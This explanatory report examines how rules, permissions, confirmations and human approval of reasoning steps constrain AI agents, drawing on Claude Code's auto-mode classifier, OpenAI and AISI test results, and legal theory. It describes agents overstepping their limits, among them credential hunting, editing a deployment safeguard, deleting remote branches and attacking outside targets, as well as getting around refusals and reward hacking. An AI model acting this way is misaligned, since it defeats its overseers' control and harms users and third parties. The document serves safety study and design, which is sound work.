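# What approval of an AI agent's reasoning steps adds to rules, permissions and confirmations

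## Four ways to constrain what an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. The OECD similarly defines agents as systems with some autonomy that sense and act on their surroundings and use tools when a goal requires them. Because agents change things outside the conversation, the people who build and use them limit what they do. They write rules about what the agent may do, set permissions over what it can reach, and require confirmations before certain actions. A fourth constraint is step approval, in which a person judges the agent's intermediate reasoning, and only the steps the person endorses earn a reward in training or go ahead while the agent works.

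Reasoning here means the text that most current models write, at some length, before they answer or act. This text, called the reasoning trace, might not accurately describe what led the model to act. A reasoning step is one part of the trace, or of a written plan, that a reviewer can judge separately.

There is no fixed rule for where one reasoning step ends and the next begins. *TRACES* (2026), a study of stopping reasoning early to save cost, found four methods in the literature and no agreement on which to use. Researchers split traces by word or sentence, by paragraph, at special markers the model is prompted to write, or by asking a model to do the splitting. Most split at blank lines, as *Reasoning Jury* (2026) also notes. A strong model could split by meaning, but its splits vary between runs, and it may alter the text. Altered text would be a serious flaw for approval, since the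 reviewer might approve a sentence the agent never wrote. For agents, a more natural unit is a thought together with the tool call it leads to.

### Rule, permission, confirmation, step approval

An incident inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, helps show how the four constraints differ. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, the agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

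A rule is a general instruction, written before the task, about what the agent should or must not do. Here it might have been "never delete a remote branch." The agent reads the rule along with its task and usually follows it, but nothing forces it to. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. A permission grants or denies access to a tool, file, account or network, and software outside the model enforces it. If the agent's account had no right to delete remote branches, the command would have failed whatever the agent had concluded.

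A confirmation is a prompt for a person to allow one specific action before it runs. The user would have seen the delete command and could have refused it, provided they noticed that it would affect the server. In step approval, a person endorses a reasoning step as an acceptable way to proceed. At some point the agent took "old branches" to include the remote ones. If that interpretation appeared in its trace or plan, a reviewer could have corrected it in a sentence before the agent wrote any command.

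| | What someone judges | When | Who judges | A case nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A kind of conduct, in general terms | Before the task | The author of the rule; the model then interprets it | The model decides for itself, perhaps by analogy |
| Permission | Access to a tool, file, account or network | Before the task; software enforces it at each attempt | An administrator or the user | The default decides: some systems refuse, others let the action through |
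| Confirmation | One specific action | Just before the action runs | The person at the prompt | No prompt appears, unless the system asks by default |
| Step approval | A reasoning step or a written plan | In training, before the reward; at run time, before the agent continues | A person who reads the step | The reviewer judges it on the spot, if the text mentions it |

Rules, permissions and confirmation triggers work only if somebody thought of the case or set a default broad enough to catch it. A system that refuses everything unlisted will block harmful methods nobody imagined, but it will also block a lot of harmless work. A reviewer of reasoning steps can catch a harmful method without a list, provided the step is readable and the reviewer has the judgement to see what is wrong with it.

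### The first three at work in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on the user's machine. At launch, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it read files freely but asked for confirmation before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Users tired of the prompts within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox, a set of permissions that the operating system enforces. Inside the sandbox, the agent can write to the project folder but has no network access by default. The number of prompts fell by 84%.

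Auto mode followed in March 2026. In this mode a second model, the classifier, answers most of the prompts in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for individual and team subscriptions in August, and by late November it was the standard starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. (Anthropic calls its settings "permission rules". In the vocabulary used here, some of them are permissions and others are triggers for a confirmation.)

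Each action the agent proposes goes through the checks in a fixed order, starting with lists of permitted and restricted actions. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, run immediately, as does anything the user has marked as always allowed. A user can also deny an action outright or require a prompt every time. Deny overrides ask, and ask overrides allow, however specific the settings are, so a user cannot make a small exception to a broad denial. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends any allow setting broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that covers every Python command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

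Edits to files inside the project folder also pass without further review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. The exceptions are edits to what Anthropic calls protected paths, which hold the repository's internal state, the agent's own configuration and the scripts that run when a shell starts. A write to one of these paths normally goes to the classifier even if the user has allowed it in advance.

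Nearly everything else also goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations beyond the project folder. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning. In the March design it worked in two passes. A fast first pass made a yes-or-no decision under an instruction to err towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsidered whatever the first had flagged. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work, the two passes together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Among 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, they let through 17%, a rough figure because it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, for example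 by treating "clean up the PR" as approval for overwriting shared history.

The classifier works from written block rules. There were more than twenty at launch, in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs
- acting on untrusted things, such as code from an unknown repository
- bypassing review or disturbing other people's work

By late November the documented list had more than forty entries. Some are very specific, such as one for a forced deletion whose target is a variable that nobody has defined in the conversation, and another for an agent that sends keystrokes to its own terminal window to operate its own controls. Entries like these look like responses to past problems, though Anthropic does not give their history. The list has also loosened in places. Pushing code straight to a project's main branch was on the block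 list in March, but the current defaults allow it.

These rules are written in prose and interpreted by a model, so they cover more than a list of forbidden commands. The classifier is also instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Some blocks are absolute, while others can be lifted by a listed exception or the user's stated intent. Anthropic's documentation sets a strict standard for intent. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting its history, but a request to force-push a named branch does.

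When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to confirm actions again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the pending action. In unattended runs, no user is present to confirm actions. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. By November, it refused the action and let the agent continue, so unattended runs no longer fall back to a person.

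### Approving steps in training and at run time

A person takes part in that pipeline by choosing settings and answering prompts, and in both cases judges an action or a class of actions. A person can also judge the reasoning behind the actions, either while the agent works or while it learns.

At run time, the agent pauses at a step until a person has reviewed it. *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for agents that combine several tools, has an unusually pure example of this, although the reviews were meant to collect labels, not to supervise a working product. An annotator first checked the agent's plan and changed it if necessary. The agent then produced one step at a time, each consisting of a thought, a tool call and its input, and the annotator marked each part as correct or incorrect. If the step was correct, the agent went on; otherwise, the annotator had to rewrite it, and the agent continued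 from the rewritten version.

Hardly anyone would work through a day of programming like this, but approving a written plan applies the same constraint in larger units. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor, send it back with corrections, approve it and then review each edit, or approve it and let auto mode handle the rest. With the last option, one approval may cover hundreds of actions, though the user has endorsed only what the plan states, and an eight-line plan leaves a lot unstated. Still, people seem willing to argue with plans. By Anthropic's count, they reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of prompts for single actions.

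During training, the model writes many traces, people judge the steps, and rewarding the steps they approve makes similar steps more likely. Since people cannot read every trace, developers usually train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict human judgements across many traces. Researchers first tested this on mathematics, and a later method called MONA applies the idea to agents.

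Approving an agent's reasoning steps during training closely resembles setting a rule. It affects every later task and requires nothing further from the user, but it changes only what the model tends to do and cannot stop a particular command. Approving steps at run time is closer to a confirmation, because it can stop a particular command but requires someone's attention at each step and leaves the model unchanged.

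### Correct steps and acceptable methods

A reviewer who endorses a step may mean that it is correct, or that the method is acceptable. Suppose a deployment fails for lack of access rights, and the agent writes that a colleague's administrator password is in a configuration file and would get the deployment through. Every statement in that step may be true, and the plan would probably work, so a reviewer checking only for errors has no reason to object. A reviewer checking the method would object because the password belongs to someone else. Conversely, an agent that proposes to ask the wrong colleague for access has made a mistake, but its method is acceptable.

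The experiments that made step-level training well known were about correctness. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained language models on grade-school word problems. They compared outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer, with process supervision, which gives feedback on the steps. For some models, the process feedback was a set of worked human solutions to imitate. For others, annotators compared the model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning false information or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The annotators produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

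The model trained on answers alone got 23.5% of problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for the model trained on worked solutions. The models differed more in how often they reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning, as in one solution that stated "there are 2 days in a day". Among problems with a correct final answer, the answer-trained model made at least one wrong step in 19.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the other model. These are loose estimates because the raters often disagreed.

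Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, and its scores agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels it had learned from (77%). Using those scores as the reward in training removed much of the faulty reasoning without human step labels, which complicates the case for collecting them. They warned against expecting the same result outside mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other settings bad conduct can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. They cited preventing such behaviour as a reason to use process supervision, but said nobody had yet tested whether it works.

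OpenAI repeated the comparison on a larger scale with harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable in context, easy to verify and a move towards the solution. They marked it neutral if it met the first three conditions but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In an early phase, they rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none were positive. When every candidate was bad, they could write a step themselves. This procedure is close to run-time approval. Many solutions got stuck in strings of reasonable remarks that made no progress, so the team switched to finished solutions and had labellers stop at the first bad step.

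The reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied those probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60, so a long solution needs consistently sound steps to score well. For each test problem, the researchers generated many solutions and kept the one with the highest score. That solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. On fresh exam questions in mathematics and science, this method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% when the reward model was trained on outcomes.

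OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also presented this as a gain for safety, because the method trains a model to produce reasoning that is "endorsed by humans". The experiment supports less than that, since Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward model and deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. No model in the study therefore learned to reason in an endorsed way. Endorsement meant that a line of working was right and useful. Nobody asked whether the method was acceptable, which hardly comes up in algebra, where there is no password to borrow and nobody to deceive. OpenAI said it was unknown how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

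Since then, work on agents has mostly judged steps by correctness and usefulness, often without a person doing the judging. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels for mathematical proofs from a formal proof checker. *PRO-CUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer through its screen, has a model reward any step that advances the task. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) does use human labels for tool-using agents, but its lowest mark covers steps that are "incorrect or harmful", so a botched search and a damaging action can receive the same score. *AgentPRM* (2025) scores a step by how likely it is to lead to the goal and how much progress it makes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains why developers use such measures. It is seldom clear whether a single agent action is correct, so they estimate it from what eventually happens. Such measures would score the use of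 the borrowed administrator password highly because it helps complete the task.

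## Why rules, permissions and confirmations miss means nobody foresaw

The agent could complete the deployment with the borrowed administrator password. A rule against using other people's credentials might stop it, as might a permission that keeps it out of the configuration file or a confirmation prompt before any login with a new account. But somebody has to write these safeguards beforehand, so if nobody thought of the case, nothing stops the agent from logging in.

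The main argument for step approval starts from cases like this. It has four premises:

1. People write rules, permissions and confirmation triggers in advance, for the means they foresee.
2. A capable agent finds means that they did not foresee.
3. Some of those means are unacceptable.
4. A person who sees the step in which the agent proposes such a means can recognise it as unacceptable.

If all four claims are true, step approval stops some harm that the other constraints let through, provided the agent writes the step down and waits for an answer. The argument does not quantify that harm. Few people would dispute that some unforeseen means are unacceptable. The claim about written safeguards is less certain, because an administrator can set a safeguard to refuse everything not on a list.

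### Counting what passes unexamined

Let P stand for the set of actions that an agent's permissions allow, F for the actions its rules forbid, and C for the actions that need a confirmation. Nobody examines the actions that are in P but in neither F nor C:

U = P − (F ∪ C)

(The sign ∪ joins two sets, and the minus sign removes the joined set from P.) If the constraints check each action separately, any sequence of actions from U also passes. There are |U|^n such sequences of n steps, where |U| is the number of actions in U.

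Suppose an agent's permissions cover 20 types of action. Rules forbid 4 of them and 3 more need confirmation, which leaves 13 it can take freely. The agent can combine those 13 into 13⁵ = 371,293 five-step sequences. Most are harmless and many are pointless, such as reading the same file five times, but no person or program has reviewed any of them.

Extra prompts reduce the number slowly. If the developers require confirmation for one more type of action, 12 types remain free of prompts and the number falls by a third, to 248,832. To get it below a thousand, they would have to leave at most three types free of prompts, and the agent would be constantly stopping for confirmation.

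The count treats a disastrous sequence and a routine one alike, so it doesn't measure risk. It also understates the variety, because "run a shell command" counts as one type of action but covers nearly everything a computer can do. Some checks do cover more than one action. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the agent's earlier tool calls, and Anthropic instructs it to treat a chain of joined commands as one action. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to assess what the script does. Such a check can stop a sequence of actions that would each pass on their own, if one of its rules describes what is wrong with the whole sequence.

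### Five cases from an incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents and has published five cases adapted from it, including the deleted branches described earlier. For each case, one can ask which rule would have been needed beforehand to prevent it.

| Situation | What the agent did | Rule that would have had to exist |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Matched remote branches to a pattern and issued a delete command | A vague request never authorises an irreversible deletion on a shared server |
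| The agent hit an authentication error partway through a task | Searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens | Use only the credentials supplied for this task |
| The user said "cancel my job" | Picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | Never delete something on the strength of a guess |
| The agent wanted to share a script for debugging | Composed a command to post it on an outside site for code snippets | Never put the user's code on a service the user did not name |
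| A deployment failed a preliminary check | Tried again with an option that skips verification | Never switch off a check because it failed |

All these rules are easy to write now, and the block list that shipped with auto mode has an entry for each case. Writing them in advance would have taken more foresight for some cases than for others. Companies have worried for decades about staff posting internal material on public sites, so the code snippet was foreseeable. The skipped check was nearly as predictable, but a rule that listed forbidden options by name would soon have failed, because every tool has its own way of turning verification off.

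The search for tokens would have been harder to block with a permission. Programmers routinely read configuration files, so denying access to them would have blocked a lot of ordinary work too. The search was objectionable because of its aim, which was to find a credential that somebody might have issued for another purpose.

In the case of the guessed job name, the user had asked the agent to cancel a job, and it tried to cancel one. A rule against cancelling jobs would have made the task impossible. A permission restricting the account to the user's own jobs would have protected colleagues' jobs, but the agent could still have cancelled the wrong one of the user's jobs.

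The rule "do nothing the user has not authorised" covers all five cases, and auto mode's instructions contain something close to it. But someone still has to decide whether a particular action breaks the rule, and the classifier got this wrong in most of its misses. The log therefore supports a narrower version of the first premise. People can write rules broad enough to cover means they never imagined, but the hard part of applying those rules is left until a particular action comes up. A reviewer of reasoning steps has to make the same judgement, but has more information if the agent has written down what it is about to do and why.

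Confirmation triggers also seem to work best for the harms that are easiest to name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions. The models ran with and without a written policy on when to pause for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. With the policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Its rate of leaking data fell much less, from 14.1% to 8.8%, and Astra's leak rate did not fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). This may be because a purchase has an obvious moment to stop and ask, whereas a leak may look like ordinary file sharing. However, OpenAI gives only examples of the policy's triggers, so there may have been one for leaks as well.

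### Why nobody finishes the list

Legal theorists studied this difficulty long before AI agents existed. The best-known account is in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart's example was a rule banning vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates. He used the term "open texture" for the way general words decide familiar cases but leave borderline ones undecided. Rules for interpreting the first rule cannot eliminate this uncertainty, because they also consist of general words.

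Hart argued that better drafting would not solve the problem either, because "we are men, not gods". Lawmakers do not know every combination of facts that will arise, and they have not fully decided what they want. Those who banned vehicles chose quiet over motorists' convenience, but they did not decide how much quiet to give up for a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. They have to decide that when the case arises, and doing so makes their aim more definite.

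Rules can also fall short because users have not yet decided what they want, a less obvious problem that may matter more for agents. A user who asks for a bug fix by this evening has probably not considered how much disruption to a colleague's work they would accept to meet the deadline. No rule can record the user's view on that, because the user does not have one yet. With step approval, the user can decide once the agent has proposed something specific.

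Hart said that rules still work well where one feature of an act outweighs nearly everything else about it. The law can forbid killing outright because the exceptions are few and easy to state. Where circumstances vary too much, it uses a looser standard such as "due care" and lets courts decide what it requires. Destroying the only backup of a company's records resembles the first kind of act, so a flat prohibition is enough. What counts as acceptable "tidying up" of a shared project depends more on the circumstances, as due care does, so a reviewer's judgement adds more there.

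The law professor Louis Kaplow analysed the same choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) by comparing the work each option takes. He distinguished between laws that get their content before people act (rules) and laws that get it afterwards, from a judge (standards). Rules usually take more work to create, but standards take more work to use, both for the people who have to work out what they may do and for the judge. If a rule takes K more hours to create than a standard but saves k hours each time somebody applies it, it saves time overall after K/k uses. For example, if a precise rule takes two extra hours to write and test, and each use saves a minute compared with a loose standard, the rule saves time overall from the 121st use on.

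Many unforeseen means turn up only once or twice, so a rule for them would often not have been worth writing even if someone had thought of the case. It can therefore be reasonable to leave a list of rules incomplete. Step approval is harder to justify for common actions. If agents propose to overwrite shared history thousands of times a week, writing one rule takes much less work than having people judge each proposal.

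Kaplow also argued that people follow a rule more closely than a standard when they can easily find out what the rule requires, because what a standard requires is decided too late to guide them. Step approval partly avoids this problem because the reviewer decides after the agent proposes a specific step but before it acts, though the agent has to wait for the decision.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Economists describe an ideal contract that specifies what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody writes such contracts, because the parties cannot imagine every situation, drafting costs money, and a court may be unable to verify some of the facts. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a gap because they expect someone with better information to fill it later. Hadfield-Menell and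 Hadfield argued that the people who write reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training, are in the same position and will regularly leave something out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrated this with a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because its score doesn't account for vases. A person hired to carry boxes would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't cover it. Courts, custom and the worker's conscience supply an implied term, and both parties relied on that when they signed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems need some way to draw on the norms around them, because no designer can write every norm into a score.

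When a contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody must have the authority to decide. Step approval gives that authority to a person. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's preferred choice carried out. A user who sees only a command may have the right to refuse it but not know enough to use that right well. Showing the user the agent's reasoning is meant to give them real authority too.

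The vase example also supports an argument against step approval. The hired worker walks around the vase without a supervisor telling her to, and an agent that could infer implied terms as reliably as she does would not need a supervisor either. Current language models contain much more information about how to treat vases and colleagues' passwords than the imagined robot did, but experiments are needed to show whether they act on it.

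### Whether capable agents find other means

Part of the case for expecting unforeseen means is theoretical. If a system always chooses the action that scores highest by its own criterion, and its designers penalise one bad action, it will take the next-best action, which may be a close variant that escapes the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, presents this as a foreseeable problem with banning bad behaviour one piece at a time. A related essay, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, points out that the system was probably taking the banned action because it scored well by the system's own measure. Similar actions are likely to score well too, and are perhaps just as dangerous.

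In the deployment example, suppose using the colleague's password scores 10, using another service's token scores 9, and asking for access scores 6 because it takes all afternoon. If a rule bans using the password, the agent will use the token. Asking becomes the highest-scoring option only when the rules ban every method that scores above 6, including methods nobody has thought of.

Language models do not rank every possible action by a score, so the theory fits them only loosely. OpenAI tested models in simulated office tasks just after they had run into a barrier they should have respected, such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. In a separate test, an automatic reviewer had refused an action and told the model not to try anything substantially similar. Sol tried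 to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, and Astra never did. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but both models appear more likely to respect an explicit refusal than an implied one. This is encouraging for rules that cover the case, but less so when the agent must infer the restriction.

OpenAI ran both tests without the outside safeguards it uses in its products, and the stakes in the first were mostly low. To estimate behaviour in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had the two models redo the final turn of each conversation with simulated tools. A monitoring model then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", which is close to a definition of unacceptable means that nobody foresaw.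 The monitor flagged Astra at level 3 or above 34 times, about once every 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times, about once every 740.

OpenAI described four of Astra's flagged cases. In one, a user asked the agent to find out why notifications were arriving twice. It took a running service's secret token from the service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat system. In another, a user wanted fake members added to a test workspace. The agent was denied access through the normal route, so it created the memberships directly in the database.

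People can disagree about whether a means is acceptable even when they can all see it. In one case, a user asked for emergency changes and told Astra to deploy them straight from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. OpenAI counts this as a serious overstep because Astra altered a safeguard, but the user had more or less asked for the result, and some users would have approved the edit.

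According to OpenAI, misconduct in coding mostly comes from eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that any action not clearly prohibited is allowed. An agent with that tendency treats everything in U as available.

The second and third premises therefore look right, but greater capability does not necessarily bring more bad means. Astra, the newer and more capable model, oversteps about half as often as Sol at the serious levels, although the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. Even at these low rates, a company that gave Astra 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect around six level-3 flags daily, before any other safeguard acted.

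### Rules that cover whatever they do not list

A rule can forbid a means without describing it. "Anything not listed is out of scope" applies to every method its author failed to imagine. In the notation above, the author of such a closed rule writes a list L of what the agent may do and forbids everything else, so the unexamined actions all lie within L. This is a strong reply to the first premise, and there is some evidence that closed rules work.

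The evidence grew out of a real incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing agents by having them attack simulated networks. According to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), the agents' instructions listed the networks to attack and named several systems as out of bounds. The agents also had live internet access so that they could download tools, but nobody had told them how they were and weren't allowed to use it.

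In 10 of the 122 runs covered by AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of lasting harm. The prompt had listed some permitted targets and some forbidden ones, but the agents acted in ways that neither list covered. AISI explained that it had been unclear that models trained to behave well needed explicit instructions about such actions.

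AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated version of the situation, and OpenAI published the results. The challenge was hard, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, although Astra could not reach any real system. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%, a reduction of about 97%.

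That is a larger effect than most safeguards have. It comes from a rule that covered every way of using the internet, including ways AISI had not thought of. Writing the rule therefore didn't require foreseeing the means, only the route, the internet, which was already known from the July incident. A rule consisting only of "anything not listed is out of scope", without mentioning the internet, might have worked as well or much worse.

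Astra often considered in its trace that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how far that affected its behaviour. The two remaining runs show that a written rule works only if the model follows it. A permission that prevented outside connections would have blocked the route completely.

In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, Astra considered scope in its trace every time and still often went ahead. OpenAI adds that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) and sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated messages (27%). In at least some of those cases, its trace showed that it knew the messages were automated. A reviewer with the power to stop Astra could have read this reasoning and would have had an obvious moment to step in. A confirmation that waited for a real person might also have been enough.

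Closed rules have drawbacks, which is why AISI did not start with them. Human attackers use the internet, and agents without it would have shown less of what they could do. AISI has since decided to require an active justification for internet access in its tests, and it is building finer controls over what agents can reach. Someone must now work out before each test which connections it needs. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but laborious to maintain, because every new capability must be configured and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

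The two passes of auto mode's classifier show roughly how much catching more oversteps increases interruptions. In Anthropic's test, the first pass alone missed only 6.6% of the real oversteps, less than half the share missed by the two passes together, but it stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. That is about 850 interruptions per 10,000 harmless actions, compared with about 40 for the two passes together. Anthropic accepted more missed oversteps in exchange for fewer interruptions. The first pass is not a closed rule, but a closed rule would force the same choice, probably with a worse tradeoff.

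Whoever writes a closed rule no longer has to predict every harmful method, but must predict everything the agent will legitimately need. This is easy for an agent that files invoices but may be impossible for one that repairs unfamiliar software, and that agent will keep running into refusals that serve no purpose. Hart's complaint that with rigid rules we decide future cases "in the dark" applies here.

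The items on the list can also become unforeseen means. AISI had allowed internet access for downloading tools, and the agents used it for something else. Keeping the list complete is also hard. Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete" when it describes the settings that auto mode suspends as too broad.

In practice, an organisation would probably combine a closed rule with some way of asking for exceptions. If the agent needed to do something that wasn't on the list, it would stop and explain why, and a person would decide. If that person judges the explanation as well as the action, this is step approval, used only for actions outside the list. The reviewer would see a small fraction of the steps, because the closed rule would cover the rest.

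### What a reviewer needs besides the step

The fourth premise, that a person can recognise an unacceptable means on seeing it, can fail when the problem comes from several steps combined. In one of OpenAI's flagged cases, a user asked for an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix the tests and merge the changes once the required conditions were met. Astra enabled every available action across the helper's connections to chat, source control and the task system, turned off approval for individual actions, and then published and scheduled the helper. A reviewer who saw those steps one at a time might have accepted each as part of setting up an automated tool. Together they created an unattended agent with far more power than the job required.

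AISI's simulated tests produced a more deliberate example. In some runs, Astra made useful contributions to an outside project so that a harmful contribution would be trusted later. Even a careful review of the useful contributions alone would have found no fault, because they had none.

The set formula also applies to reviewers. If a reviewer judges each step separately and would approve *a* of the possible steps, they would approve *aⁿ* sequences of *n* steps, including those that are harmful only as a whole. To do better than a long list of rules, the reviewer has to know what the steps are for.

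The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a similar point against Hart's park example in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). As Frederick Schauer recounts in the *New York University Law Review*, Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary sense of a word was enough to settle the clear cases. Fuller asked about a group of patriots who wanted to set up a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to say whether the rule forbids this one without asking what the rule was for. It is similarly hard for a reviewer to judge the step "list all access tokens in this folder" without knowing its purpose, because it could be the whole job in a security audit or, after a failed login, the start of the incident in Anthropic's log.

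Delegation between agents can also hide the purpose of a task. In Claude Code, an agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, and the first agent's instruction then appears where a user's message would normally be. If a check covers only the second agent's work, the task looks fully authorised, even if the user never asked for anything like it. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the first agent delegates, while it is still possible to see that the agent chose the task itself. A human reviewer assigned to the second agent would also need to see what happened before the delegation.

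Approving a plan before the work starts lets the reviewer see the goal and the sequence of steps together. The reviewer can then question any later step that does not fit the plan. This takes more attention than judging each step on its own, and it still depends on the agent stating its real purpose. A cautious reviewer may also reject a good method merely because its use is not obvious.

Some of the knowledge a reviewer needs is in neither the plan nor the trace. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give two variations of their story. In one, the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase. In the other, the vase is sacred to those same people, who believe that breaking it would make recovery less likely. A reviewer who knows only that the robot proposes to knock over a vase cannot tell these situations apart. In the example of the guessed job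 name, an outside expert could read all of the agent's reasoning and still not know whether it had found the right job, while the user would know immediately.

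## Training an agent only on steps people endorse

Like rules and permissions, reviewing steps at run time can stop a bad method, but it doesn't remove whatever reason training gave the agent to look for another. Approval during training can change that reason, because developers use it to decide what to reward.

Agents acquire much of this behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions in high-reward attempts more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Developers mostly respond by patching the reward so that the hacks they notice no longer score highly, but this doesn't address the hacks they miss.

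*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a training method that can remove the reward for some of those as well. The method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", targets multi-step hacks, in which two or more steps together achieve what none of them would achieve alone, such as switching off a check and later taking advantage of its absence. It doesn't address single-step hacks.

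### What each method maximises

Let sᵢ be the situation at step i of a task, aᵢ the action the agent takes there, and r(sᵢ, aᵢ) the reward for that step. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

The sum runs to the end of the task. E is the average over everything that might happen next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A step that earns no reward itself can therefore score well by setting up a later success.

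MONA drops everything inside the brackets and puts a forecast in its place:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must estimate this without seeing what the step leads to. To train a language model this way, developers record a whole attempt, cut it into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and train on each step as if it were a complete task.

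Suppose the deployment agent can either note down where the colleague's password is stored or write to the colleague and ask for access. Neither step brings an immediate reward. Attempts that start with the password end in a successful deployment 90% of the time, and attempts that start with the request 60%. If the reward for success is 1 and γ is 1, the two steps have values of 0.9 and 0.6 under ordinary reinforcement learning, so training pushes the agent towards the password. Under MONA, an overseer might give the request 0.7. If they see what the agent is planning with the password, they give that step 0. If they don't, they may wonder why the agent is taking notes on a configuration file and give it 0.2, which is still lower than the request's score.

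A reviewer at run time has to recognise an unacceptable means to stop it, but the overseer in this example only had to rate the bad step below the honest one, and finding the bad step puzzling was enough for that. This is the method's most attractive feature, because the worrying hacks are the ones people don't recognise.

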